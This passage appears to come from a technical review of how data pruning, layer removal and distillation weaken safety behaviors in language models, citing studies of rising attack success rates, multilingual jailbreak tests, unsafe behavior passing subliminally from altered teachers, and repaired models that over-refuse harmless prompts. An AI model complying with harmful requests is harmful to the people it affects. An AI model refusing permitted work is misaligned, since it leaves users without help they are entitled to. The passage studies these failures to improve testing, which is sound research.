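The methods so far choose a subset once and discard the rest. Dynamic pruning chooses a new subset for each pass through the data, so an example left out of one pass can return in the next. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared seven earlier methods of both kinds with its own, again on image classifiers. When the classifiers were trained on half of ImageNet, four of the seven methods gave average accuracies between 72% and 80%, but accuracy on the worst class was exactly 0%. Training on the full data gave an average of 84.5% and a worst-class accuracy of 20.7%. Three dynamic methods averaged around 84%, with worst-class accuracies between 19% and 23%.

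One of the four failures was MetriQ, a class-quota method by Vysogorets and colleagues that appears to be DRoP under an earlier name. They had reported that their quotas improved performance on the worst class in every dataset they tried, including ImageNet. The results may conflict because they trained a whole network from scratch, whereas Hassan and colleagues trained two layers on top of a pretrained network. The results at least show that quotas can fail when there are many classes.

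The result was reversed on iNaturalist, a photograph collection with 13 groups of living things. Its largest group has 196,613 images and its smallest has 381, so of the six datasets it is the most like a large instruction set with a handful of crisis conversations. When each pass used a random 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy fell from 69.7% to between 1% and 3%, and the average over groups fell from 83.6% to about 70%. MetriQ kept the worst group at 65.1%, and RCAP, the new method, kept it at 68.5%.

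RCAP also sets class quotas, and updates them after every pass. Each class's quota is proportional to the square root of the product of its share of the data and its total loss, a measure of how wrong the model currently is on that class. If two classes are the same size but one has four times the loss, it gets twice as many examples. On an unbalanced dataset, this keeps most of a small, difficult class and removes examples mainly from the large ones.

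### Where pruning did little harm or helped

Several results in the same papers count against the idea that pruning generally harms weak groups. Sorscher and colleagues compared accuracy class by class after training on all of ImageNet and on 80% subsets chosen in three ways. Accuracy stayed similar across all 1,000 classes, with a very small drop in the classes where the full-data model did worst. They set a minimum class size, which may have contributed.

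Mild pruning sometimes improved the weakest class. When GraNd kept 80% of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 39.0%, three points higher than with the full data. Vysogorets and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same tendency for EL2N when 80% to 90% of the data was kept. Methods that discard easy examples remove more from the easy classes, so the difficult classes make up more of what is left. A developer who knows which groups matter can use pruning to protect them. On CelebA, RCAP used 10% of the data in each pass and scored 91.2% on the worst group, compared with 90.1% for training on everything.

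Pretraining may also make it safer to prune more data. Sorscher and colleagues took a network pretrained on a much larger image collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Fine-tuning on 10% of the data matched or beat fine-tuning on all of it. But that result was an average over classes. Hassan and colleagues also started from a pretrained network in their ImageNet experiments, and pretraining did not protect the worst class.

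The size of the cut explains much of the disagreement. Most of the encouraging results come from keeping 80% or more of the data, or from methods designed to protect weak groups, while the most severe failures come from much deeper cuts. Developers of language models often cut deeply. For example, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* kept 10% of instruction data, and Pandia and colleagues kept 5% of Tülu 3.

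### What compressed networks lose

Research on weight pruning has found a similar pattern. Hooker and colleagues found that removing parameters from photo classifiers can leave overall accuracy intact while performance on a small subset of classes gets much worse. Holste and colleagues found that pruning hurt performance on rare diseases more than on common ones in chest X-rays. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern depends on the pruning method, using four methods, two network designs and two medical datasets. In the X-ray dataset, the most common label has 44,625 training images and the rarest has 88.

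They removed between 5% and 95% of the parameters and recorded the point at which each class had lost a fifth of its average precision, a score suited to rare conditions. With all four methods, rarer classes generally reached that point earlier and had lost more once 95% of the parameters were gone. The size of the loss varied greatly between methods.

Khalid and colleagues suspect that a network builds several overlapping ways of recognizing a common disease, because it sees so many cases, and only one or two for a rare disease. If so, removing a given number of parameters is more likely to destroy everything the network knew about the rare disease. They didn't test this explanation directly. By analogy, a behavior taught by thousands of overlapping examples might survive the loss of most of them more easily than a behavior taught by twenty. This is a reason to test rare behaviors separately,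 but it doesn't show that data pruning harms them, because data pruning removes training examples rather than parameters.

### How much carries over to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, which don't write answers, refuse requests or respond to people in distress. The experiments by Sorscher, Vysogorets, Hassan, Khalid and their colleagues used only images. Dharmasiri and colleagues used ten datasets, two of which contain text, and on those two they trained BERT, a small language model, to label sentences and comments.

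Language models could be either more or less vulnerable to pruning than image classifiers. A classifier trained without pictures of otters won't learn to answer "otter". A language model trained without examples of refusing to help with one particular poison may still refuse, because it learned about poisons in pretraining and was trained on refusals about other subjects. But a loss can go unnoticed for longer in a language model, because its behaviors don't form a fixed list that somebody can check one by one, as a classifier's answers do.

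A direct test would be to train one language model on a whole instruction dataset and others on pruned versions, then compare refusals, warnings and referrals to help in each category. Zhang, Nian and colleagues came fairly close when they used DEITA's general quality scores to select safety pairs, but they reported results by benchmark, so their experiment can't show which behaviors suffered.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested pruning at an earlier stage, pretraining, where it was itself meant as a safety measure. They scored web text for harmfulness on a scale starting at 0, the safest, and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction training, in which about 10% of the data taught refusals. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics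 problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |

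Keeping only the cleanest text made the final model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their rewritten versions of harmful pages cover the same subjects carefully. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and its history to a child. They turn the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other refuses and explains why. Their moral education texts make the same points in the form of ordinary articles.

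The filter removed harmful text rather than demonstrations of safe behavior, so this result doesn't show what happens when a fine-tuning set loses a rare refusal. The increase from filtering is five points, which might change with a different training seed. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% as the other material was added is much larger, and is better evidence that safety depends on whether the training text covers harmful subjects at all. A filter that removes every mention of self-harm from pretraining data could also remove the pages in which someone responds to it well.

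### A behavior that passes today and disappears tomorrow

None of these differences would have been visible before the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues found that ordinary and safety-pretrained models both had attack success rates near zero after instruction training, and that the rates diverged only after further training on problems unrelated to safety. The models in *LoX* also developed different failure rates after mathematics training.

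Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for such losses in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They noticed that refusals are repetitive, with half of the answers that one version of Llama 3 gave to harmful instructions beginning "I cannot provide information". They suggest that a model learns a stock refusal as an isolated habit with little connection to the meaning of the request. The model acquires such a habit quickly, and later training can overwrite it just as quickly.

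To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or an answer written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and repeated them for harmful requests it had not seen before. In this respect, learning to refuse looked much like learning to repeat an arbitrary sentence. The results for tailored answers were different, as expected, because there was no single string to memorize.

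They then tested how long safety lasted by training the safety-trained models further on ordinary, harmless instructions and testing them again on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this additional training. "Natural" answers are the more varied ones the researchers propose to replace stock refusals.

| Model and safety training | Before | After |
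|---|---|---|
| Mistral, standard preference pairs | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Mistral, natural preference pairs | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Vicuna, standard preference pairs | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna, natural preference pairs | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral, fixed refusals as demonstrations | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral, natural answers as demonstrations | 10.5% | 70.1% |

The 0.06% is one harmful answer in 1,560, over three training runs. That model would have passed any safety test, but after more training on harmless instructions it gave harmful answers to three-quarters of the prompts. Natural answers lasted somewhat longer, but they too lost most of their effect. How the refusals are written is therefore only part of the explanation. Across all the models, the study's measure of naturalness predicts durability only loosely (a correlation of 0.28).

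With standard preference pairs, Mistral was far safer than Vicuna before the additional training and far less safe after it. These are different models with different histories, so the comparison is not evidence about data selection. But the reversal does show that a low initial failure rate is poor evidence of how long safe behavior will last.

The findings of Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues are relevant to what a filter should keep, although they did not prune any data. Suppose a dataset contains both stock refusals and refusals written for the specific request. A filter that selects short, consistent answers might keep the stock ones. The resulting model could at first refuse as often as the full-data model but stop refusing sooner. A filter that removes near-duplicates might keep the varied answers and produce a model whose refusals last longer. Neither prediction has direct experimental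 support yet, and an ordinary pre-release test could not distinguish the two outcomes.

Durability therefore needs its own test. A developer can fine-tune copies of the full-data and pruned-data models on the same harmless dataset and run the same safety prompts before and after. GSM8K is a reasonable choice, since Maini and colleagues used it and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used it for a further check. The full-data model is needed for comparison because it will probably get worse too, and only the difference between the two declines can be attributed to the missing examples. The test matters most for models that other people will fine-tune, such as those with openly published parameters, and for models that the developer plans to train further before release.

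## What a distilled model fails to inherit

A student model has often had safety training before distillation begins. Distillation trains it further, so it can weaken refusals just as mathematics and instruction data did in the experiments above. Distillation also resembles data pruning because the answers a developer collects are only a small sample of the teacher's behavior. If none of the prompts mentions an overdose, the training data won't show how the teacher responds to one. Even if one prompt does, the data usually includes only one answer to it, which may leave out a helpline number that the teacher gives nine times out of ten.

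Behaviors lost in distillation are harder to find than those lost in pruning, because a developer can look through the discarded examples but not through prompts that nobody wrote.

Some kinds of distillation give the student more to learn from. In logit-based distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities guide it at each step, including steps where it goes wrong. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that on-policy distillation passed on a teacher's safety better than training on text the teacher had written. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning did.

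### Behaviors that never transfer and behaviors the student forgets

A distilled model can lack a safety behavior because it never learned the behavior from the teacher, or because it lost the behavior during training.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied student models trained on the safety reasoning of larger models. They found that the students remained less safe than their teachers, and that some kept unsafe behaviors from before the training even though they had learned to reason like their teachers.

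To detect forgetting, a developer has to test the student both before and after distillation. Forgetting may also be easier to repair, because the earlier version of the student still exists and can supply the missing answers. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes such a repair for models that fine-tuning has made unsafe. The method trains the damaged model to match the original safe model on harmful prompts, and to match its own current behavior on ordinary tasks so that it keeps the skill it gained. A behavior the student never had must come from the teacher or from new data.

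### Training on refusals in ten languages

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make small models safer by training them on a safer model's refusals. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three student models on its answers. They tested the students on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Only four of those languages appeared in the training data. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after distillation.

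| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

Gemma got much worse in every group of languages, including the group it had handled best. Its overall rate stayed between 18.8% and 21.6% across five training runs, so the training seed doesn't explain the 16.6-point rise. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent across five runs, and was largest in the three languages with the least training text. Students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

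Llama's rise could easily be chance, since its rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% across four runs, and the original rate was 12.5%. But in three of those runs, the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because more answers were invalid. An attack success rate doesn't show this change, because it counts only unsafe answers.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't know the language. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. Afterwards, the share of invalid answers fell and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much. Llama also gave fewer invalid answers in Javanese after distillation, about half as many, but many more of its answers were safe. Neither language was in the training data.

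The overall rate of unsafe answers doesn't show how much the rate varies between languages. To check GPT-4o against a second judge, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had both grade the same set of Llama's answers. GPT-4o marked 3% of the English answers and 41% of the Swahili answers as unsafe, with an average of 13% across all ten languages.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that some of the teacher's more nuanced answers were causing the damage. Another model labeled 57% of the teacher's answers simple refusals and 33% "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at some length, for example by weighing up a piece of controversial history. The remaining 10% fitted neither description and could include irrelevant answers and answers that complied with the request. The researchers then trained the students again on the simple refusals alone.

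| Student | Unsafe before distillation | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Two students became safer than they were at the start, while Gemma recovered only part of the safety it had lost. The repair also dropped the 10% of answers that fitted neither description, so it doesn't prove that the boundary answers caused the harm. Mathematics scores fell for every student, and the repair didn't restore them.

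This repair is itself data pruning. It improved the average, but it may have caused a loss that MultiJail can't measure. A teacher's longer answers are often the ones that explain a risk or suggest something safer. A student trained only on short refusals might stop doing this, and its answers would still count as safe on MultiJail. The test also has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure over-refusal.

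### Harmless training data and the prompt template

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models into smaller students from the same families, using a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. The students had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Half of the training signal came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

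The researchers ran the training twice, once with each example wrapped in a chat template and once without. The template is the formatting that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. They tested all the students with the template, as in a deployed chatbot. The table shows attack success rates on two of their four safety benchmarks.

| Student and benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
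|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Testing only on AdvBench could have missed the damage. With the template, the attack success rate against Gemma rose by 35 points on SORRY-Bench but by only 4 points, from zero, on AdvBench.

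Training without the template did much less harm in most cases, but it also taught the students less. Gemma's score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 23.6 without the template and to 30.2 with it. The smaller harm was also partly due to the test format. Students distilled without the template had lost a good deal of safety too when they were tested without it. In that format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 41.0%, up from 19.9% for the original model, and Qwen's was 57.7%, up from 44.9%. A developer who tested Qwen only with the template would have found almost no loss.

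Using the template for the student alone raised attack success by between 1 and 2.3 points, while the very large increases came when both teacher and student used it. These figures only weakly support Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the template on the student's side matters most.

They also measured how distillation changed each student's "refusal direction", which is its average activations on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. With the template, the direction changed substantially, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 for Gemma, where 1 means no change. Without it, the similarity was at least 0.97 for all three students. But Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench still more than doubled without the template, so a developer relying on this internal measure would have missed that loss.

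### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Concern about safety losses in distillation grew in early 2025, when DeepSeek released smaller models trained on R1's outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these models with both R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Test | Llama 3.3, before | Student, after | R1, the teacher |
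|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench, prompts from laws and company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| MITRE, requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 |
| Code interpreter, unsafe requests to run code | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 |
| WildGuard, jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

On the cyberattack prompts, the student was safer than its teacher, so comparing only those two would make distillation look successful. But the student's rate of unsafe answers was 4.8 points higher than before distillation, though with 377 prompts that difference could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues concluded that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but the student handled jailbreaks better than it had before distillation.

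The AirBench average also combines losses and gains. The student's safety rate was more than 20 points below Llama's in some categories, including security risks, but 11 points above it for hate and toxicity.

Later studies mostly confirm the loss. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 models and found that the ones distilled from R1 were generally less safe than the models they came from. The size of the effect varied. Two models resisted one type of attack better after distillation, but under the same type of attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama went from 7.9% harmful answers on AdvBench to 58.6%.

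*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and tested more than refusals of harmful requests. Some behaviors got worse and others improved, so no single safety score could describe all the changes. The distilled models' safety score fell from 80% to 20%. They also refused 32% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5%. They refused only 8% of questions about events after their training ended, down from 25%, although they should have admitted they didn't know. Privacy improved when the prompt included examples of protecting personal details, with the models leaking them in 5% of cases, down from 22%.

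Kini and colleagues suggest measuring how far a model has drifted from its earlier version. Their measure is the KL divergence:

D = average of log(P(answer) / Q(answer))

P is the probability the new model gives to an answer, Q is the probability the earlier model gives to the same answer, and the average is taken over answers written by the new model. The largest drift tended to accompany the worst losses. For distillation, though, drift was a poor guide to where the damage occurred. In a small distilled model, drift was above 350 on prompts meant to test for toxic language and about 27 on the harmless ethics questions. Yet across the distilled models, toxicity rose by less than three points, while refusals on the ethics questions rose from almost none to a third. Longer answers can accumulate more divergence, so drift figures for different kinds of prompts are hard to compare.

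Researchers have since tried to repair the R1 students. *RealSafe-R1* trained them on answers that R1 wrote under explicit instructions to refuse where appropriate. R1 could refuse when instructed to, which suggests that the original students lacked refusals partly because of the answers DeepSeek had collected. However, the repaired students also refuse many harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) similarly found that two other repairs of a 7-billion-parameter student raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%.

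Training a student on safe answers can weaken its other abilities, depending on which model generated the answers. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training students on safe answers from a different model family sometimes made them safer but always weakened their reasoning, while training them on safe answers they had generated themselves preserved their reasoning. A developer repairing a student should therefore test its general abilities as well as its refusals.

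### Repairing a shrunken model with teacher outputs

A study of weight pruning shows that over-refusal can also hide a safety loss. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, which made all four refuse fewer unsafe prompts. They then repaired each model by training it on answers from its teacher, the original unpruned version.

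The repair data came in six pools, one of them for safety. The researchers compared ways of dividing a budget of one million tokens (words or parts of words) among the pools. One method was a planner that ran short trials and predicted which mixture would recover the most. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the planner gave no tokens to the safety pool.

The safety test had 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. It combined the results into a balanced score:

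balanced score = (share of unsafe prompts refused + share of harmless prompts answered) / 2

| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| After layer removal and planned repair | 50% | 6% | 72% |

The repaired model refused only about half as many unsafe prompts as the original, but its balanced score barely changed because it also refused far fewer harmless ones. Removing layers caused the loss of safety, and repair without safety data did not reverse it. The planner also used the balanced score to measure safety, which probably explains why it estimated little benefit from safety data.

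Dividing the budget instead in proportion to the damage in each ability produced a model with a balanced score 9% higher than the original's. This model refused 9% of harmless prompts, which implies that it refused only about two-thirds of unsafe ones. Someone reading only the balanced score would have concluded that the model had become safer.

Dividing the tokens equally between the pools restored refusals of unsafe prompts, but the student also copied its teacher's over-refusal and turned down 59% of harmless prompts. In *SafeSteer* (2026), however, the student learned its teacher's safety without the over-refusal, even though the teacher refused nearly every harmless instruction. The better balance depends on the product, and a developer can judge it only by looking at the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts separately.

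### What a student inherits from an altered teacher

A student can also pick up a fault from its teacher. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two teacher models to different degrees, then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The students became less safe, though not by as much as their teachers. Llama students stayed safe until the teacher was severely compromised, whereas Qwen students got steadily worse as the teacher did. Control students, trained on answers from unaltered teachers, hardly changed, so the fine-tuning itself did not cause the decline.

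Each student started from the same model as its teacher, and the effect may not transfer between model families. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that carry out tasks with software tools, although its size varied a lot between training seeds. Those students scored close to normal on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Checking the training data for missing or harmful examples would not reveal this problem, so developers also need to test the teacher.

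### Comparing the student with its teacher and its earlier version

Comparing a student with its teacher shows which of the teacher's behaviors it lacks. Comparing it with its earlier version shows what changed during training. If T is the teacher's rate of unsafe answers, B the student's rate before distillation and S its rate afterwards, then:

S − T = (B − T) + (S − B)

The first bracket is the gap before distillation, and the second is the change during it. In the multilingual experiment, Gemma ended up 18.5 points worse than o1-mini. Of that gap, 1.9 points existed before distillation and 16.6 appeared during it. Llama ended up 10.8 points worse, but 9.4 of those points existed before distillation. Gemma's gap therefore came mainly from forgetting, and Llama's mainly from the teacher's safety failing to transfer.

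These are still averages, and a student can gain one behavior while losing another. Running all three models on the same prompts lets a developer sort the student's failures one by one.

| Teacher's answer | Student's answer before distillation | Likely reason the student now fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | The behavior never transferred |
| Safe | Safe | The student forgot it |
| Unsafe | Safe | The student forgot it or copied the teacher's fault |
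| Unsafe | Unsafe | Neither model had it |

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so this sorting needs several answers per prompt from each model. It also needs a starting model with safety training. Some R1 students started from models without instruction training, and comparing those students with the teacher is usually more informative.

Neither comparison shows whether using fewer prompts caused the damage. To find out, a developer needs to compare two students that start from the same model and learn from the same teacher, one trained on all the prompts and the other on the subset.

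## Testing named groups of prompts and reporting the worst

A test reveals a lost behavior only if some of its prompts call for that behavior and the developer reports the results on those prompts separately. The most direct approach is to list the behaviors that matter, build a set of prompts for each one, and fail the model if it fails on any set, whatever its average score. A model that no longer directs suicidal people to help would fail such a test even if it had become much better at refusing to write malware.

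The ImageNet classifiers that failed completely on one class despite good averages are a strong reason to test this way. But testing a list of slices can't detect the loss of a behavior nobody thought to include. Small slices also produce misleading scores, because chance alone can make a score look alarming. Simple arithmetic shows how often this happens.

### Choosing what to slice by

Evaluators usually start by grouping prompts by category of harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, as having 44 categories with 10 base prompts each. The categories fall under hate speech, potentially inappropriate topics, help with crime, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The full benchmark also includes versions of each request in other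 writing styles and with various kinds of persuasion.

A model can handle a harm well in one setting and badly in another, so a developer may also want slices for the following.

| What varies | Example of a slice | Reason to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Requests about poisons in Swahili | One distilled Llama model had far more answers marked unsafe in Swahili than in English |
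| Phrasing | The same requests as questions, instructions and fiction | The models trained by Bianchi and colleagues on questions complied more often with instructions on the same topics |
| Conversation length | Signs of distress spread over ten messages | No single message may show the danger |
| Tool use | Requests to run harmful code | One R1 student gave more unsafe answers than its starting model on code requests, but fewer on jailbreaks |

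OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has separate sections on users under 18, tasks that use tools, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and simulated users with mental health problems.

People often slice test data by whatever is easy to compute. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Yang, Hong and colleagues found 17 slicing criteria in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing test results. Subject area appeared 65 times and text length 61, but function calls only 4. Almost all the slices came from labels already in the data or from a few lines of code.

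A keyword search is a poor way to find prompts by meaning. In Yang and colleagues' example, a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier treats comments about Muslims unfairly. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns a criterion typed by the developer into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in the dataset. The developer can also add labeled examples or edit the question, which can improve accuracy but takes more effort and computation.

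Prompts sorted into the wrong group can make a loss look smaller. If a fifth of the prompts in a self-harm slice are about something else, and the two models do equally well on those, a real drop of 45 points appears as 36. That is still easy to see, and Yang and colleagues likewise found that moderately accurate slices can be good enough to reveal a weakness. A drop of five points would appear as four, which is much easier to miss.

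Combining criteria uses up prompts quickly. The 44 harm categories in 10 languages make 440 slices, so a budget of 4,400 prompts leaves 10 for each. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, present a tool that generates test prompts with a guaranteed minimum for every combination:

prompts per slice ≥ N / S, rounded down

N is the total number of prompts and S is the number of slices. The tool also lists how many prompts each slice received, so a developer can check for gaps. Apartsin and Aperstein built it to rank models for particular jobs, not to test safety, but the same guarantee would stop common kinds of request from crowding out rare ones. A developer with a limited budget could combine criteria only for the most serious harms.

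Each slice also needs its own description of a good response. The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench checks whether an answer "provides substantial content that directly assists" with the harmful request. To test for helpline referrals, the developer has to tell the judge to look for them.

A pass-or-fail label also doesn't show how bad a failure is. Fraser and colleagues describe two models whose answers to the same hate speech prompt both counted as compliance, although one was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

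### Slices from the discarded data and from harmless requests

The examples a developer pruned are a useful guide to what to test. The developer can sort the whole dataset by category, for instance with a tool like SemSlicer, and calculate the share of each category that the subset kept. If the subset kept 10% of the data overall but only 1% of the examples that warn about mixing medicines, those warnings need their own group of test prompts. So does any category left with only a handful of examples, even if it was pruned no more heavily than the rest of the data.

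The test prompts should resemble the discarded examples but not reuse them. The full-data model trained on those examples, so it would have an advantage on them even if both models had learned the general behavior equally well.

Categories that kept plenty of examples need slices too. In the example with two bell curves, the subset had the ideal number of examples from each class, but the classifier's boundary was still in the wrong place. A distilled model may have no discarded examples to inspect, but the developer can compare the prompts sent to the teacher with the list of behaviors and build slices for the behaviors those prompts don't cover.

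Every slice of harmful requests also needs a matching slice of harmless ones. All 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench are unsafe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The best matches share the subject and vocabulary of the harmful prompts but differ in what the person wants. For example, a request for a dose of medicine that would kill someone without being detected could be matched with a question about the highest safe dose for an elderly parent. If the model trained on the pruned data refuses both, it has probably learned to respond to the topic rather than the danger.

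The developer should report the two results side by side, because a combined figure can hide a loss, as the balanced score did in the layer-removal experiment by Dhoka and colleagues.

### Averages, worst scores, drops and limits

With the slices in place, a developer has to decide how to summarize them. Let F be the full-data model's score on a slice and P the pruned-data model's score, with higher scores being better. Four common summaries are:

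- average: the mean of P over all slices, weighted by size, by use or equally
- worst-group score: the smallest P
- largest drop: the largest value of F − P
- release rule: release the model only if P is at least L in every slice, where L is a limit chosen for that slice

These can give contradictory verdicts on the same model. The figures below are invented.

| Slice | Full-data model | Pruned-data model | Limit |
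|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with weapons | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Directs people in crisis to help | 96% | 84% | 95% |
| Warns about mixing medicines | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| Answers harmless medical questions | 84% | 93% | 80% |
| Average | 87% | 87% | |

The average is unchanged. The worst-group score rose from 70% to 74%, so a developer who reported only the worst-group score would say that the pruned-data model was safer. But crisis referrals had the largest drop, 12 points, and broke the release rule.

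| Summary | What it rewards | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Improvement on the prompts with the most weight | A collapse in a slice with little weight |
| Worst-group score | Improvement in the weakest slice | A collapse in any slice that stays above the weakest |
| Largest drop | Keeping what the full-data model could do | Failures that both models share |
| Limit for each slice | Bringing every slice up to its limit | Losses that stop short of the limit |

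Weighting the average by use makes it realistic, but rare situations then barely affect it. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated from the mix of conversations with an earlier model that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That estimate is useful for predicting how many violations users will see. But if only one output in 1,000 came in a conversation that invited harassment, nearly half of those outputs could violate the policy at the same overall rate.

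The largest drop doesn't account for where each slice started or how severe its failures are. A fall from 99.9% to 97% multiplies the number of failures by 30, yet it is a smaller drop than a fall from 70% to 65%. A lost warning about sunburn could also count as much as a lost warning about an overdose.

The developer can set limits according to severity, demanding 99% for one behavior and accepting 80% for another. A limit of 95% would still allow a behavior to fall from 99.9% to 95%, which is 50 times as many failures. Setting a maximum permitted drop alongside each limit addresses this. The developer should also fix the limits before running the test, because otherwise it is easy to settle on limits that the model happens to meet.

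### Why the worst of 44 categories looks so bad

Suppose a model refuses exactly 90% of all possible harmful requests in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, so no category is weaker than the others. A test with ten prompts per category will still usually make at least one category look weak.

The number of refusals out of ten follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k refusals is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of ten, times 0.9 to the power of k, times 0.1 to the power of 10 − k.

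| Refusals out of 10 | Probability in one category |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% |
| 9 | 38.7% |
| 8 | 19.4% |
| 7 or fewer | 7.0% |

A score of 70% or lower is therefore unlikely in any particular category, but there are 44 categories. The probability that every category scores at least 80% is 0.93 to the power of 44, or about 4%. In the other 96% of runs, the worst category scores 70% or lower. It scores 60% or lower in 43% of all runs.

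Splitting the prompts into smaller categories makes the problem worse. With ten categories of ten prompts, the same model would score 70% or lower on its worst category in about 52% of runs. A developer who splits broad categories into narrow ones will therefore tend to report a lower worst-category score even if the model hasn't changed.

Small slices also make a release rule likely to block good models and pass weak categories. A rule that requires a refusal rate of at least 80% in every category would block this uniformly good model 96% of the time. A category with a true refusal rate of only 70% would still meet the threshold 38% of the time.

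Reporting the largest drop has the same flaw. If two models both refuse 90% of requests in every category and fail independently, at least one category will appear to drop by 30 points or more in about 74% of comparisons. This happens less often when both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

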